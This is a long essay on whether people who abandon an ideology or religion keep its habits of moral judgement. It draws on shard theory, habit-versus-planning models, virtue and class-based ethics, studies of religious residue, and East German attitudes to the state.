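Pope and Turner's account leaves open how separate the shards are. Some shard theorists guess that even advanced shards don't have their own world models, partly to avoid suggesting that the head is full of little people. If the former activist's shards all share one world model, then when she learns that managers are at fault no more often than anyone else, every shard that uses this fact would use the corrected version, and only the strength of the shards' bids would take longer to change.

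Others doubt that the model is fully shared, because what people remember depends on their mood. Someone who is upset remembers bad things about her life more easily than someone who is happy. Also, according to one theory, people value an option by recalling experiences of it, and these memories come from separate networks in the brain and must take turns influencing the decision. A child's memory of licking juice and finding it sweet would then be a tiny world model that contains nothing about having to say thank you.

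If this is right, there is another reason the former activist lags. When the manager raises his voice, she may first remember cases from her movement years in which the boss was guilty. Memories of what she has learned since come to mind later or not at all. Her beliefs would then depend on the situation, even though she gives the new ones whenever someone asks her calmly. A friend could test this by asking her on a quiet evening, and again in the middle of a quarrel, how often the stronger party is at fault. If she says 50 per cent in the evening and 80 per cent in the quarrel, she may be using different memories each time.

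A more speculative view is that human values consist mainly of associations between words. Children learn what words like "fair" and "greedy" mean, and which words go with approval or disapproval, from how people around them talk. The approval or disapproval then spreads to words that often appear nearby. Someone who hears "manager" next to "greedy" for ten years may come to dislike managers without ever hearing an argument against them. In a new situation, people can ask themselves what they *should* do and plan from what they associate with "should".

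This view makes the lag easy to explain. The former activist could revise many of her verbal associations over a few months of reading and conversation, while the mental routines she had learned through practice changed more slowly. But the associations can lag too. If "manager" still sounds bad to her, she may condemn a manager without asking about power. In that case, her verdict should be milder if a written account calls him a "coordinator" instead. If she is following the habit instead, the new title should make no difference, as long as she can still tell that he is in charge.

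### Telling the two answers apart

Both theories predict that the former activist will judge better at home than in a meeting, either because planning is more accurate when it is quiet (the reliability account) or because the cue is missing (shard theory). To test which explanation is right, an experimenter could seat her in a quiet room, with no time limit, and show her a video of a quarrel in which a manager shouts. If reliability decides, she should mostly follow her new values. If the strength of the cue decides, she should still tend to condemn the manager, and extra time should help only if it makes her think of fairness.

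She might also reach different kinds of verdicts under the two accounts. The reliability rule uses only one estimate for each move, so the other has no effect on that move's value. In shard theory, bids add up, so we would expect more compromises, such as a mild rebuke for both colleagues. This test is less clear-cut, because a brain that averaged the two estimates, weighted by their certainty, could also produce compromises.

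So far, the reliability account has better evidence, though most of it comes from experiments on rats pressing levers. The account explains when long training leads to habits and when it doesn't, and the effects of brain damage suggest that there are two partly separate systems. However, Daw and colleagues acknowledged that there was little evidence about how the brain compares the two systems' uncertainties.

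The account also assumes that both systems evaluate the same moves. If habits influence what comes to mind, as the experiments with dinners and months suggest, "hear both sides" may not occur to the former activist. The planner then has no estimate for it, so even a very reliable planner can't choose it.

Shard theory can describe this case, since a shard that isn't active doesn't influence her verdict, but it can describe nearly any other case just as easily. If she condemns the manager, one can say that the power shard was more active, and if she hears him out, the fairness shard. To test the theory, someone would have to measure how active each shard is before she gives her verdict, perhaps by stopping the video early and asking what she is thinking about.

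## How can judging by virtue or by power outlive the ideology that taught it?

The former activist's question about power is part of *judging by position*, which means assessing an act by where its doer and its target stand in a hierarchy of power. Marxists and others have defended this way of judging at length. An older rival, *judging by virtue*, means assessing an act by the character or inherent worth of the person who does it. People convert from each to the other, and either could leave habits in someone who has rejected it.

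### Judging by virtue

Aristotle gave the classic account of judging by virtue in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in the fourth century BC. He holds that a just act is one that a just person would do. Someone who does such an act is just only if he also knows what he is doing, chooses it for its own sake, and does it out of a settled character. People acquire that character through practice, much as builders learn by building. An Aristotelian who hears about a lie therefore wants to know what sort of person told it and whether it was typical of him.

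The best reason to judge this way is that we can learn so little from a single act. A treasurer who keeps accurate accounts may be honest, or she may expect an audit, and anyone deciding whether to leave her alone with the money needs to know which.

Friedrich Nietzsche describes a cruder version in the first essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). He claims that ancient nobles first called themselves good, then called their acts good because nobles did them. "Bad" was an afterthought, a word for the low and common. Nietzsche argues that words for high rank gradually became words for good character. Greek nobles, for example, called themselves the truthful, unlike the lying common man. His history is speculative, but he describes a recognisable way of judging, in which people decide someone's worth before that person does anything.

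The noble version also shows where judging by virtue goes wrong. A judge who has already decided who is good will excuse a good man's lie as a lapse but take the same lie from a bad man as proof that he is bad. Aristotle is less likely to make this mistake, because he thinks that character comes from conduct and that someone can act unjustly without being unjust. But even an Aristotelian can mistake the effects of pressure for character, for example by blaming a theft on greed when the thief was hungry.

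### Judging by position

Leon Trotsky had led the Red Army in the Russian Civil War, and his critics accused the Bolsheviks of thinking that the end justified any means. He replied in *Their Morals and Ours* (1938) that a slave-owner who uses cunning and violence to put a slave in chains and a slave who uses them to break the chains are not equals "before a court of morality". *Our Morals and Theirs*, an essay by Wayne Price on The Anarchist Library, summarizes the argument as saying that oppressed people who cannot free themselves otherwise may resist, even if they have to kill and even if some people die by accident.

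The comparison rests on a theory of morality, which a review of the pamphlet on the website In Defence of Marxism restates with approval. According to this theory, moral rules depend on the society, the period and above all class interests, and a true morality would defend the interests of humanity, which the working class represents. *On Their Morals and Ours* (1938), an anonymous summary, adds that in bourgeois democracies an ideal morality masks the interests of the bourgeoisie.

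Trotsky thought that even an act by the oppressed was justified only if it led towards the end of oppression. He rejected methods that set workers against each other, or that taught them to worship leaders instead of relying on themselves.

The best reason for judging by position is that the same act or rule can affect the strong and the weak very differently. If a law forbids both masters and slaves to use force, the masters lose very little, because the slaves are already in chains.

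People who judge by power typically go wrong by considering only who is stronger and who is weaker, and never the act itself. They can also miss that the positions have changed. Revolutionaries who take over a state are no longer the weaker party, but they may go on excusing themselves as if they were. Victor Serge, a revolutionary who had supported the Bolsheviks, criticised Trotsky's dogmatism in his 1940 *Unpublished Manuscript on Their Morals and Ours*. According to its translator, Serge admitted that the germs of Stalinism were present even in Bolshevism's heroic period.

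### One lie, told twice

A manager falsely tells his workers that a firm across the river has offered to do their work for less, so they accept a 5 per cent pay cut. A year later, the workers falsely tell the manager that the same firm has made them an offer, and he restores their pay.

An Aristotelian first looks at the liars' character. She asks whether the manager has dealt honestly with people for twenty years or lies like this every spring. Aristotle calls falsehood bad in itself, and he thinks worse of people who boast for money than of those who boast for honour. Both sides lied for money, so she condemns both lies, and she blames the two sides differently only if their characters differ. One of Nietzsche's nobles would decide faster. He would assume that the workers lied because people like them lie, and that the manager had his reasons.

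Someone who judges by position first asks who depends on whom. The manager could dismiss the workers, and they had no way to check his story. His lie took money from people who had less than he did and made them afraid for their jobs, while the workers' lie won back what they had lost. A person who judges this way therefore condemns the manager's lie and excuses the workers'. Trotsky's further condition could change the verdict on the workers' lie. If their spokesman invented the offer without telling the others, he deceived his own side and taught them to depend on a clever leader.

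Now suppose the workers own the firm and can dismiss the manager whenever they like. The person who judges by position has to reverse his verdicts, but the Aristotelian may keep hers. If the manager turns out to be a habitual liar, the Aristotelian thinks worse of him, but the discovery matters little to the person who judges by position.

### Two converts

Suppose the former activist has adopted an ethics of character. Her world model used to include the belief that people in the same position behave alike, so knowing that someone was a manager gave her most of what she needed. She now believes that managers differ as much as anyone else. Her reward model used to give a high score to any outcome in which the weaker party gained, but now gives one to honest dealing, whoever gains by it. Yet when she hears about the lie, she still asks first who is stronger.

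The question still makes sense on her new view, since an Aristotelian also cares whether someone lied under threat. But power should be one circumstance among several, and she should usually consider it after finding out what happened. A better sign of habit would be if two managers of equal rank quarreled and she started looking for some way in which one had more power than the other.

The other convert is a retired headmaster who taught for thirty years that an institution is only as good as the people in it. Then he read Marx and joined a socialist party. He used to believe that firms cut wages because greedy men ran them. He now believes that competition forces owners to hold wages down, and that a kinder owner would have to do the same or go bankrupt. His reward model has changed too. He used to want upright people in charge, and now wants to abolish the arrangement that gives owners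 such power. But when he hears of a wage cut, he still looks for the owner's greed, and he talks about capitalists as wicked people.

Marx declined to do this. In the preface to the first edition of *Capital* (1867), he says he treats individuals only as personifications of economic categories. He adds that his standpoint is less able than any other to hold an individual responsible for the relations that made him what he is. The headmaster agrees with this passage whenever his reading group discusses it.

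His habit is harder to spot than hers, because he would condemn the wage cut under both his old and new values. The only difference is whether he blames the owner himself or the owner's relation to his workers. To spot the habit, one would have to show him a warm-hearted owner who cuts wages because his rivals have, and a cruel owner who pays well because workers are scarce. Under his new theory, both owners stand in the same relation to their workers, so if he forgives the first and rages at the second, he is still judging by character.

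The headmaster may have learned some of this anger from his new friends, though. Di Basilio, in *Trotsky's Their Morals and Ours, Revisited*, sees a tension between Marxists' distrust of abstract moral pronouncements and their rejection of exploitation and racism. *Revisiting Their Morals and Ours*, a New Politics article, points out that leftists who avoid moral language still accuse people who switch sides of "selling out", which is a purely ethical charge. If he picked up the word "wicked" at party meetings, using it is a new habit, not one that survived from his earlier beliefs. Someone who knew him before he read Marx could say how he talked about owners then.

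### The question, the verdict and the standard of proof

A convert could change the question she asks first, the verdict she tends to reach or the standard of proof she requires, and keep the other two as they were. The former activist, for example, might learn to ask what happened before she asks who is stronger, and still decide against the manager every time.

A verdict can become automatic even if a person reasoned her way to it each time. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that if habits come from repetition alone, deliberate choices strengthen them too. Ten years of carefully reasoning to the conclusion that "the manager is at fault" would then leave much the same habit as ten years of shouting it.

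The standard of proof is how sure she has to be before she condemns someone. Suppose that wrongly condemning a person costs A and wrongly clearing him costs B. If the probability that he lied is p, condemning him has an average cost of (1 − p)A and clearing him has an average cost of pB. It is better to condemn him when

p > A / (A + B)

In her movement years, she thought clearing a lying manager was four times as bad as condemning an honest one, because his lie would cost many people money and a false accusation would only embarrass him. By that weighting, she should condemn a manager when the probability that he is lying is above 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. For workers she reversed the weights, which raises the threshold to 0.8. She now thinks the two errors are equally bad whoever is accused, so her threshold should be 0.5.

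Suppose both sides in the pay dispute claim to have believed in their offers, and the evidence makes each side 60 per cent likely to have lied. By her present standard she should condemn both, but with her old thresholds she condemns the manager and clears the workers. She would do this even if she asked all the right questions in the right order and estimated every probability correctly. This would feel to her like ordinary caution about accusing people. Nobody states such thresholds aloud, so her friends would have to compare her verdicts across many cases to notice.

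The headmaster may have kept a different standard. He used to write a boy off after a single shabby act, and now a single wage cut convinces him that an owner is greedy.

Some people who convert from one ideology to another might keep their whole style of thinking. In *A Psychology of Ideology*, Zmigrod (2022) argues that psychologists have paid too much attention to what ideologues believe and too little to how they think. She describes ideological thinking as rigid about doctrine, resistant to evidence, favourable to an in-group and hostile to out-groups, whatever the ideology. A person could in principle adopt the opposite ideology and still think this way. But Zmigrod offers a framework for research, not evidence that converts keep this style. They could also have thought this way before they adopted either ideology.

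### Values attached to acts

Explaining the converts by habit requires four assumptions: people can attach value to an act itself, apart from its results; they can also attach value to a mental act, such as asking a question; they learned these values; and the values survived the conversion. Experiments on moral judgement support the first assumption fairly well. Support for the second comes mostly from research outside morality. The third is true of some moral reactions and false of others. The experiments described here did not test the fourth on anyone who had changed creeds. Even the general link between politics and the distinction between acts and outcomes is recent. Hannikainen and Cushman, in *Act versus Impact*, knew of no earlier work that had explicitly applied the distinction to political psychology.

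The distinction comes from Cushman's *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013), which uses it to explain why people judge two ways of sacrificing one person to save five differently. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Most people say that one should flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person, but few say that one should stop it by pushing a man in front of it. Cushman proposes that a model-based system compares the outcomes and favours saving the five in both cases, while a model-free system gives pushing a low score because pushing people has usually led to distress and punishment since childhood. The model-free system doesn't give flipping a switch a low score, because that has rarely hurt anybody.

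In a 2012 experiment that Cushman describes, he and his colleagues asked people to perform harmless acts that looked harmful. Participants fired a heavy metal replica of a gun at the experimenter's face, hit a plastic baby doll against a table, or took a hammer to a pipe inside a trouser leg. Their peripheral blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, more than when they made similar movements without the pretend harm or watched someone else perform the acts. They knew nobody would get hurt. If the acts had merely made them imagine an injury, watching should have had the same effect, but it had no more effect than the similar movements did.

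Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) asked whether this kind of aversion also affects how people judge others. In the studies that Cushman summarises, participants rated how upset they would be by nasty but harmless acts, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and by bad outcomes that involved no such act, such as seeing a footballer break his leg. People who most disliked the acts were also the most likely to condemn someone for sacrificing one person to save several, even when the tests were two years apart. Dislike of the outcomes predicted these judgements weakly or not at all. This correlation doesn't prove that the aversion causes the condemnation.

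Most of the participants who fired the replica gun were Harvard students who had presumably never shot anyone. Cushman suggests people can learn the value of an act from films or what others tell them. He cites experiments in which people learned to fear a signal just by watching someone else get a shock. A movement could therefore teach its members to recoil from an act by telling stories about it.

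On mental acts, Cushman points to research on working memory. A poker player, for example, keeps the rule "suppress emotions" in mind during the game and drops it afterward. Reward-trained circuits deep in the brain appear to control which rules enter working memory and when. Cushman suggests that people may apply explicit moral rules, as they select familiar goals, because doing so was rewarded in the past. If he is right, an old way of judging needn't feel like a gut reaction to be a habit. The former activist could apply hers slowly and consciously.

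He also says the theory has limits. The aversion to sibling incest, for example, is a response to the act rather than its results, but it seems to be partly innate. So a moral reaction that ignores outcomes is not necessarily learned.

Another of Cushman's findings may help explain the headmaster. People usually think it worse to poison someone than to withhold the antidote. Cushman argues that a stored value needs an act to attach to, so condemning an omission takes deliberate thought. In a brain-imaging study, people who condemned harmful omissions more strongly showed more activity in regions involved in cognitive control, but those who condemned harmful actions more strongly did not. Exploitation, as Marx describes it, can go on while everyone keeps to the contract and nobody does anything unusual. The headmaster may therefore find it easier to condemn a man who cut wages than to condemn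 a relation between classes. This is a guess, since nobody in these studies judged an economic system.

### Reasoning that stops too early

Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adds a third system, the Pavlovian one, which makes people shrink from whatever they expect to be bad. In her account, the three systems "vote" for actions, and the more support an action has, the more likely people are to take it. The Pavlovian system can also interfere with planning, because people may stop thinking ahead when a step brings them to something horrible, which she calls *pruning*.

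She uses it to explain another version of the trolley problem. Each life saved counts as +1 and each life lost as −1. If someone saves five people by diverting the trolley to a side track where one man stands, his death and the rescue are on separate branches. A planner who prunes the death is left with +5, so diverting the trolley looks even better than it is. If a switch instead opens a trapdoor and drops the man in front of the trolley, his body stops it. The five survive only because he is hit, so a planner who prunes his death and everything that follows from it loses the rescue too and is left with 0. The true total is +4 in both cases, but people judge it worse to open the trapdoor.

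The headmaster may do something similar with the workers' lie. The workers got their pay back only by lying. If thirty years of dealing with boys' lies make him recoil at the word "lie", he may stop there and never consider the pay they recovered. He would then condemn the workers, even though he now believes a lie should be judged by what it does for their class. Reminding him of his new values wouldn't help much, because he would have stopped thinking before he applied them. It might help to tell him the story backwards, starting with the families who could pay their rent again.

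This extends Crockett's proposal well beyond her examples. She does offer some support for the general picture. Stress shifts people from planning towards habit in other tasks, and it also seems to make them less willing to sacrifice one person for several. She is fairly optimistic about change, because imagined experience can retrain the model-free system. In her view, the Pavlovian urge to withdraw from something bad is fixed, but people can learn to expect a different outcome.

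### New reasons for an old verdict

Psychologists have found that people condemn some acts without being able to explain why. For instance, when people are asked about a family that eats its dead pet, they look for someone who was harmed, and many still say the act was wrong after accepting that no one was. Cushman suggests that the verdict comes from a value stored for the act itself, while the justification comes from model-based reasoning, which evaluates acts by their outcomes, so people look for a bad outcome to justify the verdict.

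A convert's justifications would then change before her verdicts do. The former activist still condemns the manager, but now she says that he lacks integrity. The headmaster calls an owner greedy, then talks about the rate of profit. Their friends hear the new vocabulary and assume that the new values produced the judgement. One way to check whether they did is to take away the stated reason. The former activist might learn, for example, that the manager sincerely believed in the rival offer. If she immediately finds a different fault in him, and then another when that one fails, she probably had the verdict before she had any of the reasons.

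Scott Alexander admits in *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, that he would hesitate to touch HIV-infected blood on a chair, even though he knows he can't catch the virus that way. If he had to choose between eating the blood and inventing a false reason why the experts were wrong, he would invent the reason. In practice, he tries to just admit that he is being silly. He thinks people who can't do this try to justify the reaction, and that whole communities may form to help them.

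### How a rule loses its reason

Alexander also describes how a rule can become separated from the theory behind it. Most people can't work out from scratch what to eat or whom to punish, so they rely on rules of thumb. He distinguishes four levels at which someone can hold such a rule. The table gives his example of punishment and extends it to judging by virtue and judging by power.

| Level | Punishment | Judging by virtue | Judging by position |
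|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit model | Working out which penalties deter people | Working out from someone's past whether to trust him | Working out who can harm whom with impunity |
| Feeling | Anger at a wrongdoer | Disgust at a liar | Indignation at a bully |
| Essence | A crime leaves the world out of balance | Some people are simply wicked | Some people are simply oppressors |
| Endorsed value | Wrongdoers must suffer, even if it deters nobody | The wicked must be blamed, whatever they did this time | One must side with the weak, whatever happened |

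An argument against the movement's sociology challenges only the explicit model. Someone who sees the manager as essentially an oppressor doesn't need the sociology, so she can give it up without seeing him differently. Alexander is writing about people who endorse the value at the bottom of the table. A cognitive shard would be an essence that still comes to mind after a person has withdrawn that endorsement. On this view, a convert who held her old creed mainly as an explicit model should change faster than one who held it as an essence. But the essay offers no evidence about converts, and Alexander calls some of the political studies he cites "very questionable and preliminary".

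He also argues for keeping some of these rules, because explicit models often leave out something important. The first doctors to feed patients entirely through their veins didn't know that people need chromium, and some patients developed a strange form of diabetes and died. Similarly, the former activist's old question may protect her from mistakes that her new ethics doesn't account for, such as believing a manager over his underpaid workers because he has better manners.

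### Habits of liking and disliking people

The headmaster's trouble is with a kind of person, so it matters whether people form habitual attitudes to others. *Model-Based and Model-Free Social Cognition* (Hackel et al., 2019) studied this. Sixty-five people spent 150 rounds hiring financial advisers, who appeared in two pairs. In each pair, one adviser had invested in a stock called Axiom and the other in one called Zephyr, so the two Axiom advisers were equally useful. The payouts of both stocks kept changing. Someone who chose by planning, and had just done well with one Axiom adviser, should have been equally keen to hire the other.

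Participants mostly behaved like planners, with an average weight of 0.83 on a scale where 1 means pure planning. But they were somewhat more likely to return to a high-paying stock if they could reach it through the same pair of advisers. Afterwards, they tended to like advisers who had paid off for them personally, beyond how useful those advisers now were. Across all participants, this effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), but it was clear among people who had relied more on model-free learning. The game is a version of the two-step task, so some participants may have misunderstood it, although everyone first had to learn which adviser led to which stock.

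The experiment did not test whether the liking would outlast a change of goals. An earlier experiment by Hackel and colleagues (2015) came closer. People first played a game in which partners shared money with them, some giving larger sums and others a larger share of what they had. They then picked a partner for solving puzzles, where generosity would be useful but past payments would not. They favoured partners who had given a larger share, but they also still favoured those who had given larger sums.

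A recent study gives a reason to be careful with such results. Kurdi and colleagues (2019) had found that people's automatic attitudes to invented groups did not change when the facts did, and concluded that these attitudes were model-free. Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025), in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, repeated the procedure with 751 people. Choosing one group, such as the "Niffians", led to a certain shape and then a gain of 5 points, while choosing the other led to a different shape and a loss of 5. The shapes then swapped outcomes, with neither group present. Participants adjusted their choices when told to earn points, but on a test of automatic preferences they still favoured the first group as much as before.

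Melnikoff and Kurdi suggest that participants had drawn a conclusion about character. The first group seemed to have meant well, and a swap made without its knowledge was no reason to think otherwise. Participants did rate that group as morally better, and the swap didn't affect this. But the difference was tiny, at 0.09 standard deviations, and by one of the paper's own measures (a Bayes factor of 1.09) the data were almost as likely if there was no difference.

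Their other experiments replaced the groups with pinecones and seeds, which powered a machine that fed or watered a piglet. When the goal changed from growing the biggest pig to growing the smallest, or when food and water swapped their effects, automatic preferences shifted. On one test the preference fell by almost half, and on another it disappeared. So an automatic preference can change with new goals and new facts, at least when it concerns pinecones and seeds and was learned over only twenty rounds.

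The headmaster's flash of dislike for an owner may therefore not be a habit. He may still believe, apart from any economic theory, that people who get rich from other people's work are bad, and his reaction may follow rationally from that belief. Suppose he learns that this owner sold his house to avoid dismissing anyone. The dislike should soften as soon as the headmaster takes in the news if it rests on a belief about the owner's character. If it is a cached value, he will still bristle when the owner walks into the room, even though he accepts the news and perhaps repeats it to others.

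## Do people who leave a religion or a political system keep its ways of judging?

Millions of people have left a church or seen their political system collapse. Decades before psychologists surveyed such people, philosophers claimed that old ways of judging survive these changes. But the philosophers were mostly writing about whole cultures, and a culture can keep an old way of judging even if nobody alive ever held the beliefs behind it.

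### Words that outlive their reasons

Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, argued that the moral "ought" is a relic of belief in divine law. The ordinary "ought" is harmless, as when we say a machine ought to be oiled because it runs badly without oil. But saying that someone "morally ought" not to lie implies something like a verdict of guilty. In her account, Christianity took from the Torah the idea that God's law requires good conduct, and over the centuries "ought" came to suggest being bound by a law. The word kept its solemn tone after people stopped believing in the lawgiver, as if they still had the notion of a "criminal" after they had abolished and forgotten criminal law and its courts. She recommends dropping the moral "ought", if that is psychologically possible, and points out that Aristotle managed with words like "unjust" and had no general word for "wrong".

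One reply is that some of the most important medieval and early modern Christians did not use "ought" this way. Thomas Aquinas distinguished what the law compels a person to give from what she owes because virtue requires it. Francisco Suárez held that when God forbids something bad, he adds an obligation to a duty people already had. If their "ought" never depended on legislation, someone who stops believing in the lawgiver loses one reason for saying people ought not to lie, but she may have others, and she can go on using the word without confusion.

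In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argues more broadly that people still use moral language after losing the ideas that made sense of it. He compares this to an imagined world in which the public blames scientists for a series of disasters, and mobs burn laboratories and books. Much later, people collect the surviving pages and argue about relativity without knowing what the theory was for. In the tradition that began with Aristotle, moral rules were meant to guide people from what they happened to be to what they could become if they fulfilled their purpose as human beings. Early modern thinkers gave up the idea of such a purpose but kept the rules, and then tried in vain to derive them from human nature as it is. As a result, he thinks, debates about abortion or war never end, because each side argues from a fragment of a different lost moral scheme.

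Jeffrey Stout replied in *Ethics after Babel* (1988) that such disputes stand out against a background of agreement. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that torturing people for fun is wrong, and two people who agreed on nothing could hardly argue about abortion.

Even if Anscombe and MacIntyre are right, they have not shown that anyone has a cognitive shard. A child of atheists can learn the solemn "ought" from her teachers, but she never held a belief that it could outlast. Researchers can look for shards by comparing people who left a creed with people in the same society who never held it, because whatever the culture teaches everyone should appear in both groups.

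### People who have left a religion

Psychologists call the difference between these groups *religious residue*. Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues looked for it in three studies in *Religious Residue* (2021). The first included 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about 21 per cent of whom had left a religion. Young (2020) describes the results in *People who have lost their religion show "residues" of religious past*. In all three places, those who had left a religion came between the currently religious and the never religious in how helpful they considered themselves and in whether they wanted everyone in a group to do well or only themselves.

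In the second study, which tested behaviour, 1,626 participants could donate part of their payment to Save the Children and offer between 5 and 15 minutes for an extra survey. The currently religious donated most and the never religious least, with the formerly religious again in between. But among those who agreed to do the extra survey, the currently religious offered more time than the other two groups. Young adds that everyone had first answered questions about their religious identity, which may have reminded former believers of what their religion expected of them. Van Tongeren thinks this is unlikely to have mattered, because participants also answered many other questions.

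*Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) comes closer to measuring how people judge. It measures how strongly people endorse five "moral foundations", concerns that can guide a judgement: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In samples of 312 and 957 people, the currently religious endorsed them most, the formerly religious less and the never religious least. Two of the researchers wrote in *Faith still shapes morals and values*, an article in The Conversation, that fairness was an exception, because former believers supported it about as much as believers did.

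A middle score can have several causes. Suppose believers average 5 out of 6 on purity, people who never believed average 3, and those who left average 4. Those who left may each have dropped one point, or half may have stayed at 5 while the other half dropped to 3. Or they may already have averaged 4 in church, and left partly because they had never cared as much about purity as the people around them. In that case, leaving didn't change their average, and there may never have been a strong religious habit to persist.

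A research poster, *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), suggests that the last possibility should be taken seriously. Only 20 per cent of the former believers in its sample of 1,304 American adults said they had once been deeply committed. The poster also reports no significant differences between the three groups in cooperative moral values, such as loyalty to family and deference. It used a different questionnaire from the earlier studies, and a poster is weaker evidence than a full paper, but the result is a reason not to treat residue as settled.

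Someone may also leave a religion without giving up its beliefs. Gayman (2026), in *New research shows God-believing 'nones' align closely with religious Americans*, reports that 35 per cent of Americans with no religious affiliation believe in God, another 28 per cent believe in a higher power, and 16 per cent are atheists. These figures don't separate people who left a religion from those who never had one. Those who believe in God resembled religious Americans in their views on abortion, school prayer and the death penalty. Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *To Hell With the Devil*, examined negative religious beliefs that linger after people leave. A woman who still half believes in hell may be horrified by blasphemy because of that belief.

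The more basic problem is that these questionnaires mostly measure what people value. When a former Catholic says that loyalty matters to her, the simplest explanation is that it does. She may have decided to keep that part of her upbringing, or she may never have connected it with God. Her answer isn't evidence of a cognitive shard, because she may still hold the value behind it. Donations have the same problem, since former believers may give to charity because they still think they should.

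Friends and family can also keep old behaviour going. The third study in *Religious Residue* used annual data on 31,604 New Zealanders and found that people who stopped identifying as religious were much more likely to keep volunteering than to quit when they left religion. But someone who volunteers with friends from church has reasons to continue after losing their faith. In *No Longer Religious, but Still Spending Money Religiously*, DeWall and Van Tongeren found residue in shopping as well, and they list rituals and community as influences in the subtitle. A former believer may buy a nativity set, for example, only because her mother is visiting for Christmas.

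### Following people as they leave

Studies that question the same people repeatedly can show whether the residue fades. The National Study of Youth and Religion surveyed American adolescents four times over ten or eleven years, until they were in their mid-to-late twenties. *Religious Identity and Morality* uses data from 2,071 of them, again finds residue in the moral foundations, and suggests that it may erode over time. The Conversation reports more firmly that the longer ago people left religion, the more their morals and values resembled those of people who had never been religious.

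This is what one would expect if a habit were losing its support, but people who left longer ago have also had more time to rethink their values and find new friends. Because the participants were still under thirty at the end, the study can't show whether the fading continues or stops partway. The fading may also have started before they left. Hardy, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) followed 1,144 participants who were religiously affiliated in the first three surveys, and found that prayer and church attendance were already declining during adolescence. Adults often change gradually too. *Individual-level changes in religious/spiritual beliefs and behaviors over three decades* followed British parents and found that moves between "yes" and "not sure" about God, or between "not sure" and "no", were much more common than moves between "yes" and "no". If someone's faith fades over fifteen years,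 there is no clear date from which to measure a lag.

The effect also depends on what people left and which values the researchers measured. The same American study found residue in how much people valued security, conformity and tradition, especially among former evangelical Protestants. Gayman (2021) notes in *'Residue effect'* that evangelicals tend to take part more in their religion and hear more of its messages, so the residue could be an effect of practice. But leavers were more likely than people who had never been religious to endorse self-direction, achievement and the pursuit of pleasure. The researchers speculate that these were new freedoms for people whose religion had restricted them.

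Former believers also overshoot in politics. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) combines eight samples from three countries, totaling 11,017 people. Former believers were more liberal than believers and, when the adult samples were pooled, more liberal than people who had never believed. Among 1,857 adolescents and young adults followed over time, leaving religion predicted a more liberal outlook later. If religious habits of judging had simply carried over into politics, former believers should have fallen between believers and people who had never believed.

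People may change what they call themselves faster than they change how they react. The former activist might call herself a moderate, and even defend managers a little too eagerly, while still asking first who holds the power. But the finding shows that leaving a creed can either push people away from its judgements or leave them attached to them.

People who joined a religion are a useful comparison because they have no earlier religious habits to explain their values. The small group of them in the National Study of Youth and Religion valued security even more than people who had been religious throughout. They may have learned this from their new congregations, or they may have joined because they already valued security. Gayman reports that the study could not establish which. If people choose a religion to suit values they already have, others probably leave one for the same reason.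 Some of the difference between leavers and everyone else would then have existed before they left.

### East Germans after 1990

When East Germany ceased to exist in 1990, its supporters and opponents alike became citizens of the Federal Republic. Who chooses to leave is therefore less of a problem here than in studies of people who leave a religion. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that East Germans, especially older ones, favoured state intervention more than West Germans did. They also found that the two groups were growing more alike, and estimated that the difference would take one to two generations to disappear.

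The data came from a large German panel survey, which asked in 1997 and 2002 who should be responsible for people's financial security when they are unemployed, ill, old or in need of care, and who should protect families. The answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces". In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to choose the state, depending on the question. By 2002 the gap had shrunk by about 4 to 6 points.

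The survey repeated the question in 2017, and economists who added the new answers found that convergence had slowed sharply. At the pace of 2002 to 2017, the gap over unemployment should have closed by 2025, but the gap over illness would take another 98 years to close, and the gap over care in old age or disability another 208. Such extrapolations are fragile, but they suggest that the estimate of one to two generations is optimistic.

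Much of the later convergence came from younger people replacing older ones in the sample. Between 2002 and 2017, the gap over unemployment fell by 6.8 points in the whole sample, but by only 0.5 points among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years. Where the gap narrowed within this group, it did so mainly because West Germans moved towards the East German view. The reported effects, which adjust for age, income and other circumstances, together suggest that East Germans supported the state about as strongly in 2017 as in 1997, or more strongly.

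On this measure, the old judgement hardly faded in twenty years, whereas religious residue seems to fade within about ten. A habit that had lost its support should have weakened over two decades, so something probably still supports this judgement. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* mentions the possibility that decades of state intervention and indoctrination convinced people that the state is essential to their well-being. But that conviction would be a belief, and nobody had asked these people to give it up. Unified Germany also kept large public pension and health insurance systems, so people could still rely on the state.

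Present hardship explains part of the gap too. People in regions with more unemployment wanted more from the state, and unemployment was higher in the east. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of having lived in East Germany by roughly a quarter to a third.

The two populations may also have differed before communism. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that the areas on either side of the later border already differed socially and economically before the Second World War. It also notes that a fifth of the eastern population fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and that those who left were not a random sample. Defenders of the communist explanation answer that the gap is widest among the oldest East Germans, who lived under the system longest. But people born before 1946 were also the most able to leave before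 the Wall. If those who disliked state control left and those who accepted it stayed, the oldest group would favour the state most even if communism had changed nobody's mind.

The East Germans who had opposed the regime come closest to the imaginary converts. Questions asked in 2018 identified people who had joined the demonstrations and opposition movements of 1989 and 1990. In 1997, even these people had favoured state support more than West Germans did in four of the five areas. Some East German attitudes had apparently survived their rejection of the government. These may still be values they hold, since many people who oppose a dictatorship have no objection to its pensions. A shard would show in someone who now thinks the state should do less but still asks first what the state will do whenever a neighbour loses his job.

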